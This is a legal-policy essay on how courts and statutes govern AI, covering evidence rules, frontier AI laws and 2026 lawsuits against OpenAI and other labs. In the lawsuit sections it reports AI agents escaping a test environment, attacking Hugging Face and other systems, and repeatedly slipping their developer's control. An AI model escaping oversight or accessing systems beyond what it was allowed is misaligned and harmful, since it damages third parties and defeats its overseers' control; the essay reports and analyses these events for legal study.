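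The accompanying note reverses the English presumption. It says judges should consider warning jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable simply because a machine produced it. Judges should also ask whether the training data represents the population in the case and whether independent evaluators have had access to the system. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually exclude the evidence unless an expert can show how developers trained the system and that it has a low error rate. The drafters say a system becomes this hard to explain when it has "developed the ability to program itself". A model that no longer learns can be just as hard to explain, but the reliability test would work equally well for it.

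The redraft would probably not have helped the subpostmasters. It defines AI as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, but Horizon kept accounts. A shortfall on a branch's screen is also closer to a business record than to an expert's opinion. The original term would have been more likely to cover Horizon, although the comparison with expert testimony would still have been an obstacle. The committee met a fair objection by narrowing the draft to AI, since lawyers had feared disputes over every routine printout, but it left out the kind of software behind the largest known failure.

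On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to publish the redraft for comment until technology experts had examined it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that it would be more than three years before any version could take effect. The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was needed at all, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rulemaking, amid worries about the burden on lawyers and the difficulty of defining AI.

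The committee is also holding back a draft rule on deepfakes, partly because only fifteen judges in a survey had dealt with the issue. Having few known cases is less reassuring for software errors, which can go unnoticed in court. Misra's trial looked like an ordinary theft case to the judge who heard it. For now, a party who offers a program's output without an expert may have to meet only Rule 901's older standard for authenticity, which requires enough evidence for a jury to find that the process "produces an accurate result".

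## Frontier AI: what statutes require and what courts have been asked

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The European Union, California and New York passed laws on frontier developers before any court had decided how a company should build or test such a model. But judges may have stated similar duties earlier, in disputes over other products. Since September 2026, claimants in California have asked courts for orders that go well beyond these statutes.

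### The three statutes

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill in September 2024 that would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid catastrophic harm. A year later he signed SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026 and mostly requires them to disclose how they manage the risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a kind the statute lists, such as a biological attack, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control.

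New York's RAISE Act was stricter than SB 53 when legislators passed it in June 2025. It would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on condition that legislators bring it close to SB 53. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

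The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to fine them since August 2026.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations, though the Commission can designate other models |
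| Company size | Main duties apply above $500 million in yearly revenue | Above $500 million in yearly revenue | No minimum |
| Safety plan | Publish a framework and comply with it | Publish a framework and comply with it | Evaluate the model, try to make it misbehave, and reduce systemic risks |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay |
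| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who work on critical safety risks | No section of its own | The EU's general whistleblower directive applies |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A developer can calculate the number of operations before anyone has tested the model. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, would pass the EU's threshold in under 12 days and the American one in about 116. This count is only a rough guide to danger, because better training methods can produce a more capable model with fewer operations. SB 53 therefore requires a state department to recommend updates to its definitions every year from 2027.

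### The nearest precedents

The duty to publish a safety framework came from company practice. Anthropic published one in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December. SB 53 made such promises enforceable. The closest court ruling is *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which arose after ice cream made by Blue Bell caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Delaware's highest court let a shareholder sue the directors because the board had allegedly made no effort to set up a system for monitoring food safety. But the directors owed that duty to the company, and the court did not require them to tell the public anything.

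The EU's duty to evaluate models and reduce their risks is closer to ordinary negligence law. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a precaution. A court could reason the same way about a developer that skipped a safety test, but only after someone suffered a loss. The AI Act extends the principle by requiring the test in advance.

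Courts have required companies to warn people in danger, but not to report to the state. General Motors learned that the power brakes on its 1953 Buicks were failing and told dealers to repair them, but did not tell the owners. Michigan's highest court held in *Comstock v. General Motors* (1959) that it should have. In *Tarasoff* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. British Columbia's lawsuit over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge may test how far this reasoning extends. The province alleges that OpenAI could have prevented the shooting by warning police about the attacker's use of ChatGPT, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

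California's courts acted before its legislature to protect whistleblowers. In *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield* (1980), an employee alleged that the oil company had dismissed him for refusing to help fix petrol prices. The California Supreme Court allowed him to sue, even though employers in the state could normally dismiss people for any reason. Later judgments limited such suits to dismissals that violated a policy already found in a constitution or statute. SB 53 goes further by protecting an employee who reports a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, whether or not the company has broken any law. It covers only staff responsible for critical safety risks, so other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

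No court had stated a rule resembling the computing thresholds. Even the four-fifths rule for hiring tests came from federal agencies. The nearest precedent for the penalties is punitive damages, such as those against Ford Motor Credit in 1969. Courts award them only to a claimant whom the defendant has already harmed, and the US Supreme Court has held that they should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. Under SB 53, a company can owe up to $1 million for a late report that hurt nobody. The EU's limit for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million.

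Only the whistleblower rule builds directly on a duty that judges had already created. Most of the other rules apply familiar ideas about care and warning before there is a claimant to bring a case.

### California v. OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

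In the main incident, in July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). California also alleges that OpenAI's agents gained access to other targets, including foreign government databases with health information, and compromised some of OpenAI's own systems. The state says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

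The state argues that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack because it deliberately removed safeguards during testing, used an environment with known weaknesses, and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had got out. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. The state argues that this contradicts OpenAI's public assurances about secure test environments and constant oversight.

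The complaint relies on two broad and much older laws. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and judges have worked out most of what those words cover. The state also alleges a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with something a whole community shares, such as clean water or safe streets. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the release announcing the suit, California Attorney General Bonta's office argued that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

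A California precedent supports the nuisance claim. In 2017 an appeal court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous, and required them to pay towards removing it. But that case began in 2000 and ended with a settlement in 2019. Lead paint also stays on the wall until someone removes it, whereas the attack on Hugging Face is over, so the state has to show a continuing danger in some other way. That may be why the complaint emphasises the other losses of control so heavily. Judges outside California may be less receptive to the claim, as Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to treat a drug company's marketing of opioids as a public nuisance.

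The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code but not SB 53, though some of the allegations closely match SB 53. According to Headwaters Wire, the state says OpenAI failed to carry out the continuous monitoring promised in its Preparedness Framework. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their published frameworks. The Unfair Competition Law lets courts treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice, so a breach of SB 53 could support a claim under it.

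### The missing records

Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena for documents on 30 September. The state says the company answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

SB 53's reporting rule may not supply this information, because it covers few kinds of incident. A developer must report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, or the theft or alteration of model weights if someone is injured. Public accounts of the Hugging Face attack describe unauthorised access to computers, not injuries. The rule also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke it. OpenAI's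 agents were being tested on their hacking skills, but the test was not meant to make them attack another company. Lawyers could argue either way about whether OpenAI had to report the attack.

The EU's AI Act might not have helped either, because its duties concern models that a provider places on the EU market, and an experimental model in a company's own test environment may fall outside them. Legislators in both places wrote their definitions before anyone had seen an incident of this kind.

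The state could also get the records through a lawsuit, because a judge can order a defendant to hand over relevant documents. The subpostmasters obtained Fujitsu's log of known errors this way. Bonta has won concessions without a judge. By October 2025 his office had finished a year-and-a-half investigation of OpenAI's corporate restructuring. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General, 2025) reported that negotiations had secured concessions on safety and on the use of charitable assets. But OpenAI needed to resolve his objections before it could restructure, whereas it has less reason to volunteer evidence for a lawsuit against itself.

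### The order sought and OpenAI's answer

The state is asking for an injunction and an order to end the alleged nuisance. It also wants OpenAI to give up or repay money, and each defendant to pay civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) describes the repayment as restoring what people and organisations lost through OpenAI's practices.

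The penalties depend on what counts as a violation. If a judge counted 80 losses of control, the two defendants together would owe $400,000. But in 1973 a California court counted one violation for each person who received a misleading statement. If 100,000 customers had received a false assurance about safety, the limit would be $250 million for each defendant. The claim about misleading statements could therefore cost OpenAI far more than the claim about the attacks.

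OpenAI has so far responded through the press, saying it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The tug owners in 1932 also pointed to industry practice, without success. The argument may still affect the remedy, since a judge might hesitate to impose conditions on OpenAI that its competitors do not face.

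### The LASST suit

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, had sued OpenAI in the same court on 29 September. It alleges that the Hugging Face attack broke California's computer crime law, which forbids knowingly accessing a computer without permission, and was also an unlawful business practice. LASST asks for an order forbidding OpenAI to access computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents, and seeks no damages.

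Hugging Face itself has not sued, so LASST must show that it suffered a loss of its own. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that Hugging Face's reasons were structural, but he did not specify them in the remarks that Bot Mutiny quotes. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society and the public on the incident. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association that had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. The association had to show that the work served its existing mission and was separate from preparing its lawsuit. LASST easily meets the first condition, but OpenAI will probably argue that briefings by a litigation group are part of the litigation.

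LASST also relies on AB 316, which bars defendants in California from blaming the AI, but it still has to prove that the company accessed Hugging Face "knowingly". LASST alleges that employees or officers either caused the access with actual knowledge or deliberately avoided finding out (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

The early computer cases give limited help here. In *Bockhorst*, the judges found that the insurer knew about the accident because several of its employees had heard about it. In 2020, Singapore's highest court had to decide what a cryptocurrency platform's trading partner knew when two programs made a deal at an absurd price. It looked at the programmer's state of mind, because the program could do only what he had written. Nobody wrote the steps that OpenAI's agents followed. LASST quotes an independent report in which some agents'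 reasoning described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical". A court would have to decide whether that reasoning is evidence of what the company knew, or only of what its software produced.

### The suit against five companies

On 12 November four nonprofits asked the San Francisco court to stop frontier development at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, and their lawyers include Whitmer of LASST. Like California and LASST, they rely on the Unfair Competition Law. The practices they call unlawful include developing systems that improve themselves and AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

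Irreplaceable Education Fund and others' *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) takes much of its evidence from the defendants. It cites a 2025 estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of about a 25% chance that AI's future will go "really, really badly". It also cites a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity", and Anthropic's warning to investors that all insurers combined might be unable to cover a catastrophe. The claimants argue that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent harm from systems they do not fully understand.

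These statements make it hard for the companies to call the danger fanciful. But a warning about what the whole industry may cause does not show that a particular company is breaking the law now. No statute bans the practices on the nonprofits' list, and SB 53 allows a company to develop frontier models as long as it meets the law's disclosure and reporting duties. The companies will probably argue that the claimants are asking a judge to make a decision that California's legislators and governor have declined to make.

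The California Supreme Court held in *Cel-Tech* (1999) that a judge may not condemn conduct that a statute clearly permits, but that a statute does not permit conduct merely by failing to forbid it. SB 53 requires disclosure without declaring any model safe or lawful, so it probably does not block the nonprofits' claim. The nonprofits would still have to persuade a judge that a general law on business practices can justify halting an entire line of research.

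### Florida and the other states

Florida made a similar request earlier. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026 under the state's consumer protection law and for public nuisance, and sought to hold Altman personally liable. On 28 September he asked for a temporary order to stop OpenAI building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). He filed the request in rural Highlands County.

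Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that many of their claims resemble ones that state attorneys general had recently settled with Meta over teenagers' use of social media. These suits concern what ChatGPT does to its users, a kind of question courts have long experience judging, while the suits over agents that escape during testing concern people who never used the product.

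The three California suits had produced no reported ruling by early December 2026. In September, a federal judge in Fort Pierce sent Florida's suit back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*), which settled only which court would hear the case.

### The Garcia ruling and California's chatbot law

A court ruled on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, before California passed its law on them. In May 2025, Judge Conway in Florida let Megan Garcia's suit against Character Technologies over her son's death proceed, treating the company's app as a product for some of her claims. Governor Newsom signed California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, that October, and it took effect in January 2026.

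Under SB 243, a company that runs a companion chatbot must tell users that it is not human if a reasonable person might be misled. The company must also have and publish a protocol for handling messages about suicide, including referrals to crisis services. For users it knows to be minors, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. From July 2027, it must report to the state each year on its crisis referrals. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

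The dates are evidence against the ruling being the source of the law. Senator Steve Padilla introduced the bill in January 2025, almost four months before Conway ruled. Garcia appeared with him at a press conference in April, when the bill had its first committee hearing, and his office cited her son's death as a reason for the bill. The Senate passed it about two weeks after the ruling. On 26 August, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died that April, sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's part in his death. The *Litigation Case Study* from the Center for Humane Technology, which advised the family's lawyers, reports that the chatbot mentioned suicide six times more often than Adam did. Legislators gave the bill final approval about two weeks after the Raines sued.

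The ruling and SB 243 also differ in content. Conway decided whether a jury could hear claims about defective design, but did not say which safeguards a chatbot should have. SB 243 lists safeguards but does not classify chatbots as products or mention her ruling. She had also declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. This may have reassured legislators who feared a constitutional challenge, but they had already written the bill.

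The publicity about the deaths therefore explains the law better than the ruling does, and the two rules at most converged. Garcia's lawsuit still mattered, because much of that publicity came from her October 2024 complaint. The Tech Justice Law Project, which helped bring the Character AI suits, credits them with raising public awareness and says its own work focused government attention on harmful chatbots. The group has an interest in saying so, but the order of events supports it, since legislators responded to Garcia's allegations months before any judge considered whether her claims were legally sound.

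## Whether lawsuits can govern frontier AI

The publicity around Garcia's lawsuit helped to prompt California's chatbot bill months before a judge first ruled on her claims. Supporters of litigation hope for more than publicity. They want judges to set the rules for frontier developers case by case, so that legislators need not guess what the technology will become. Their argument has five premises:

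1. Courts stated the lasting principles on computers before legislatures did.
2. Those principles apply to frontier AI.
3. Cases reach a decision in time to affect what developers do.
4. Courts can obtain the facts.
5. The threat of damages makes developers careful.

The argument depends on all five. Good rules are of little use if judges apply them years late, and even a prompt judgment cannot help people already killed in a catastrophe.

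### Who stated the principles

The record supports the claim about principles in several fields, where courts set out rules before legislatures enacted similar ones. American judges were holding companies responsible for their computers' mistakes by the late 1960s, and they created the doctrine of disparate impact in 1971. In 1983 Germany's Constitutional Court explained why linked data can be dangerous even if each item is harmless on its own.

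But legislators have often acted before courts. France restricted automated decisions in 1978, and Congress required agencies to verify computer matches in 1988, 25 years before Michigan began using a program to accuse people of fraud. The European judges who ruled on credit scores and teachers' postings relied on the GDPR.

Defenders of the courts can fairly reply that judges gave content to vague early statutes. The EU, for example, promised an explanation for automated decisions in 1995, but the Court of Justice did not define what that meant until 2025. In such cases, however, courts and legislatures worked together. American judges have little comparable legislation to interpret for frontier AI, since Ramakrishnan describes the existing regulation of model development and release as "anemic".

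### Old principles and new models

Negligence is the principle that transfers most easily, because everyone already owes a duty to take reasonable care not to injure others or damage their property. In May 2024, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung) described a hypothetical case in which researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment through a weakness in the company's containment and damages millions of machines. It argued that existing law could plausibly make the company liable. Two years later California sued OpenAI over agents that had left a test environment, so a court may soon face a similar case.

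The type of loss causes more difficulty because negligence law mainly protects against physical injury and property damage, and gives more limited protection against distress or purely financial loss. An AI agent that breaks into a company's computers could cause weeks of lost work without injuring anyone or destroying anything. Criminal misuse is another obstacle, because courts often excuse a defendant if someone else's crime was unforeseeable. AI companies have warned so often about misuse that they would struggle to call it unforeseeable. But some courts have shielded gun makers even from foreseeable misuse, and judges could extend the same protection to AI developers. Each state has its own law on these points, so the answers may differ.

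Ramakrishnan proposes two changes that judges could make themselves. They could allow claims for financial or emotional harm when a model does something that would be serious wrongdoing if a person did it, such as fraud. They could also borrow the "malfunction doctrine" from product liability. If the brakes of a new car fail on the way home from the showroom, the buyer can reach a jury without identifying the faulty part. Likewise, someone whose savings an AI agent stole could reach a jury without showing which step in the agent's training went wrong.

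He prefers negligence to product liability partly because it applies more widely. Product liability fits poorly with models that a company uses only internally, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models. The old principles carry over reasonably well, but judges would have to adapt them, and each adaptation would require a suitable case and probably an appeal.

### Ten systems and their delays

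The table compares ten pairs of rulings and statutes from earlier sections. Start dates are often known only to the year, so the wait for a ruling is the difference between calendar years. The other delay is in completed months where the dates allow.

| System | In use from | Decisive ruling | Statute | System to ruling | Ruling to statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duke Power's hiring tests (*Griggs*) | 1965 | March 1971 | November 1991 | 6 years | 20 years 8 months |
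| State Farm's computer (*Bockhorst*) | By 1969 | 1972 | June 2000 | 3 years | 28 years |
| West German census | Planned for 1983 | December 1983 | December 1990 | Under 1 year | 7 years |
| Dutch childcare benefit | 2005 | October 2019 | Mid-2020 | 14 years | About 8 months |
| Italian teacher transfers | 2016 | 13 December 2019 | 31 March 2023 | 3 years | 3 years 3 months |
| Post Office Horizon (*Bates*) | 1999 | 16 December 2019 | 24 May 2024 | 20 years | 4 years 5 months |
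| SyRI | 2014 | 5 February 2020 | June 2024 | 6 years | 4 years 4 months |
| Glovo's scores | 2015 | 25 September 2020 | 11 May 2021 | 5 years | 7 months |
| Hesse's police platform | 2017 | 16 February 2023 | Summer 2023 | 6 years | About 5 months |
| SCHUFA's scores | 2008 | 7 December 2023 | 20 November 2026 | 15 years | 2 years 11 months |
| **Median** | | | | **6 years** | **3 years 10 months** |

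The wait for a ruling matters more to the case for litigation than the delay between ruling and statute. Seven of the ten systems had been running for five years or more before the decisive judgment. After the judgment, the court's rule applied until the statute passed. American workers, for example, could sue under *Griggs* for the twenty years before Congress wrote it into law, although *Wards Cove* made those suits harder to win near the end of that period.

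Ten hand-picked cases are limited evidence. The sample leaves out systems that a statute addressed before any court ruled on them, such as Michigan's, and rulings that no general statute has followed, such as *Pintarich*. A ruling from 2020 or later can appear in the table only if legislators responded quickly, which makes recent delays look shorter than they may turn out to be. Choosing the dates also involves judgment. The SCHUFA row, for instance, ends on the day the new rule took effect, seven months after the Bundestag voted for it. Using the earlier date would not change the median, but a different set of ten cases could. Courts can be quick when the harm is easy to see. In Arkansas, a federal judge ruled against the state in the same year that an algorithm began cutting home care.

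Frontier models change much faster than any of these systems did. In May 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues gave GPT-4, Gemini, Llama 3 and Claude 3 as examples of frontier systems. Anthropic introduced Claude 3 in March 2024 and Claude 4 fourteen months later. At that rate, a six-year wait for a ruling would span five generations of models. Ramakrishnan cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that scores on a coding benchmark rose from 60% to nearly 100% of the human baseline in one year.

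A legal principle can outlast the technology it was first applied to. Courts still use a 1932 judgment about tugs without radios as a guide in cases that don't involve tugs. Findings of fact become outdated sooner. If a jury decided in 2032 what a careful developer would have done in 2026, its verdict would compensate the victim but give developers little guidance on the models they were building by then.

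### Three years of *New York Times v. OpenAI*

Claimants have tested the speed of the courts most thoroughly in copyright. When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, lawyers could already see that judges would have to decide whether a company may train a model on copyrighted text without permission. *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026) reports one count of 105 copyright suits filed against AI companies by the spring of 2026. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and by May 2026 the court's log of filings and orders in the case had more than 1,300 entries.

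OpenAI argues that training is fair use, the American exception that allows some copying without permission. In September 2026 the federal government supported OpenAI, taking the view that training on copyrighted texts should not expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. The next month the publishers asked the judge not to rule that training is fair use, Law360 reported in *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*. On 2 November they were still waiting for a decision on summary judgment, which would let the judge settle questions without a trial. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported that their claims covered 10.8 million works. The losing side will probably appeal.

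The technology has changed while the case has been pending. The first version of ChatGPT could not search the web. Rijo also describes a brief from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and took neither side. The foundation argued that training was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers probably was not.

Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown, argues that delay also changes the outcome. While a case is pending, the defendant builds a business on the disputed practice, customers come to depend on it, and investors commit money. He calculates that the planned 2026 capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft would rank as the world's 25th largest economy, between Sweden and Argentina. Few judges would want to endanger that spending with a debatable reading of fair use. The one large payment so far, Anthropic's $1.5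 billion settlement with authors, followed a ruling about pirated copies, and the judge had not held that training itself was unlawful. Wilf-Townsend hopes the fair use argument wins and says that others who share that hope may not mind this result, but he thinks courts should settle such questions before so much depends on them.

Delay in settling the law can also slow the adoption of AI. A hospital that does not know who would be liable for an AI system's mistakes may decide not to use the system, and it would hesitate longer if the law stayed unsettled for years.

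Germany's 2023 ruling on police software partly supports the argument. Hamburg lost its unused power at once, while Hesse, whose police relied on their platform, kept a similar power for another seven months. Established use therefore affected the remedy, but it did not stop the court from ruling against the law. The Spanish Supreme Court also ruled against Glovo after the company had built its business on self-employed couriers. But none of these defendants had invested on the scale of the largest AI companies.

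### Injunctions and postponed statutes

Courts can act much faster than this when they have to. Anthropic had refused to let the US Defense Department, which the government now calls the Department of War, use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government had never applied to an American company, and barred military contractors from doing business with it.

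Anthropic sued on 9 March. On 26 March, Judge Rita F. Lin granted a preliminary injunction, an order that protects a claimant until the court decides the case. She ruled for the company on the merits on 27 August, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. Lin is also the judge in the much slower *Mobley v. Workday*, so the difference in speed has little to do with how quickly she works.

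Trump and Hegseth had published their orders and their reasons on social media, so Judge Lin could compare them directly with the law without working out how a model behaved. She found it likely that the government had punished the company for criticising it in the press, and had given the company no chance to respond. In *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), she wrote that the wider question of who decides which uses of AI are safe was "not for this Court to answer".

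Someone who asks a court to stop a dangerous model faces a harder test. In a 2008 case about naval sonar and whales, the US Supreme Court held that a claimant must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster might be a good reason for a legislature to act, but a judge could not easily call it likely. Such requests therefore work best against a known act with an immediate victim.

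Quick relief is also provisional. Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes, and a separate court, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge to one of the designations. On 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one, accepting that the company's restrictions could cause military operations to fail (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). After seven months, two courts had ruled in opposite ways on much the same conduct, and the government's appeal against Lin's injunction was still open in October.

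Even so, legislation is not reliably quicker. The EU's rules on high-risk AI systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that companies were worried because they lacked the technical standards that would tell them how to comply. In May 2023 the European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write them by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it meets the corresponding duty, so without standards each company had to interpret the law itself.

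EU legislators therefore postponed the rules. The amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). It delayed the rules for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring by sixteen months, to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products by a year. Only one of the standards had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only gained time. If she is right, the same problems will return in 2027.

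The AI Act's rules for listed uses will apply more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, which is longer than the median wait for a ruling in the table. Colorado also delayed its AI law, which never took effect. Meanwhile, a European applicant rejected by software can still sue under the GDPR, which is a strong reason to keep the courts available.

The statutes on frontier models have moved faster, however. The Council and Parliament added the EU's duties for general-purpose models to the 2021 proposal, and those duties have applied since August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT appeared. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Neither statute deals with most of the disputes that individual users bring, but both were in force before courts had answered the main copyright question.

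### Getting hold of the facts

Litigation can force a company to reveal information that no statute requires it to publish. In the New York Times case, the evidence includes 20 million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's expert found 24 that reproduced articles word for word, or about one in 830,000, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). Lawsuits can also expose how little evidence supports a decision. After Anthropic sued, the government had to submit the documents that justified its decisions, and Judge Lin wrote that "the record is slim" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

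But such evidence can take years to obtain, and the public may never see it. OpenAI's full brief is under seal, so outsiders cannot check how its expert searched the conversations or what counted as a match. In July 2026 the publishers asked the judge to penalise OpenAI, accusing it of deleting conversation logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search for their articles in its training data and in ChatGPT's answers (Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). If the accusation is true, well-funded claimants with experienced lawyers went two years without knowing about the tools most useful to them. A family suing over one person's injury would be even less likely to find out.

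Most strong claims also settle. *America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership*, an essay from the free-market R Street Institute, criticizes lawsuits for often hiding useful information behind confidentiality agreements. The case over Sewell Setzer's death settled before a trial could examine how the chatbot worked.

When a case does go to trial, judges and jurors have to evaluate technical evidence. They can hear expert witnesses, but van der Merwe and colleagues point out that many leading researchers have close professional and social ties to the companies. AI Frontiers published a warning in 2025 that judges without deep technical knowledge could make decisions with unintended effects on AI development.

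Lawsuits are also limited because a court can only order a company to hand over evidence that exists. Ramakrishnan argues that the fear of liability discourages developers from investigating the risks of their own models. If a developer tests whether its new model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, finds some danger and releases the model with imperfect safeguards, the test report will be the claimant's best evidence. If it never runs the test, the claimant has to prove that a careful company would have done so. Even if a court found the company negligent for not testing, the claimant would have no results to show the jury, and the public would have had no warning.

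Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislators could remove the incentive to avoid testing, for example by requiring the tests or by counting them as evidence of care. The EU's duty to evaluate the most capable models partly does this, because a company can no longer avoid creating a record of the tests. The safety frameworks published under SB 53 at least give a claimant's lawyer a list of the tests the company promised to run.

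### When liability deters

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, gave the standard account of deterrence in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He compared liability, which makes a company pay after it has caused harm, with regulation, which tells it beforehand what to do. Which works better depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, how likely victims are to sue, and what each system costs to run.

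Liability is well suited to activities that companies understand better than officials do. A builder knows the site, so it makes sense to let the builder choose the precautions and pay if they fail. Frontier developers also know far more about their models than any regulator does, but nobody understands the risk of catastrophe well, and liability gives the companies a reason not to learn more about it. Their knowledge is therefore a weaker argument for liability than a builder's is.

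A more serious problem is that a company can't pay more than it is worth, so any harm beyond that amount adds nothing to its expected loss. Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk each year of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the company can lose at most $500 billion, so its expected loss is only $500 million a year. A precaution that costs $1 billion a year and halves the risk would reduce the expected harm by $5 billion a year. It would reduce the company's expected loss by only $250 million, so a company that cared only about money would not take the precaution.

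Managers may respond to such risks even less than this calculation implies. Dean Ball's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that managers tend to avoid thinking about extreme costs. Ball would like AI companies and their customers to divide most risks by contract in exchange for protection from lawsuits, but he accepts that this would not address catastrophes. It would also do little for bystanders, who have no contract.

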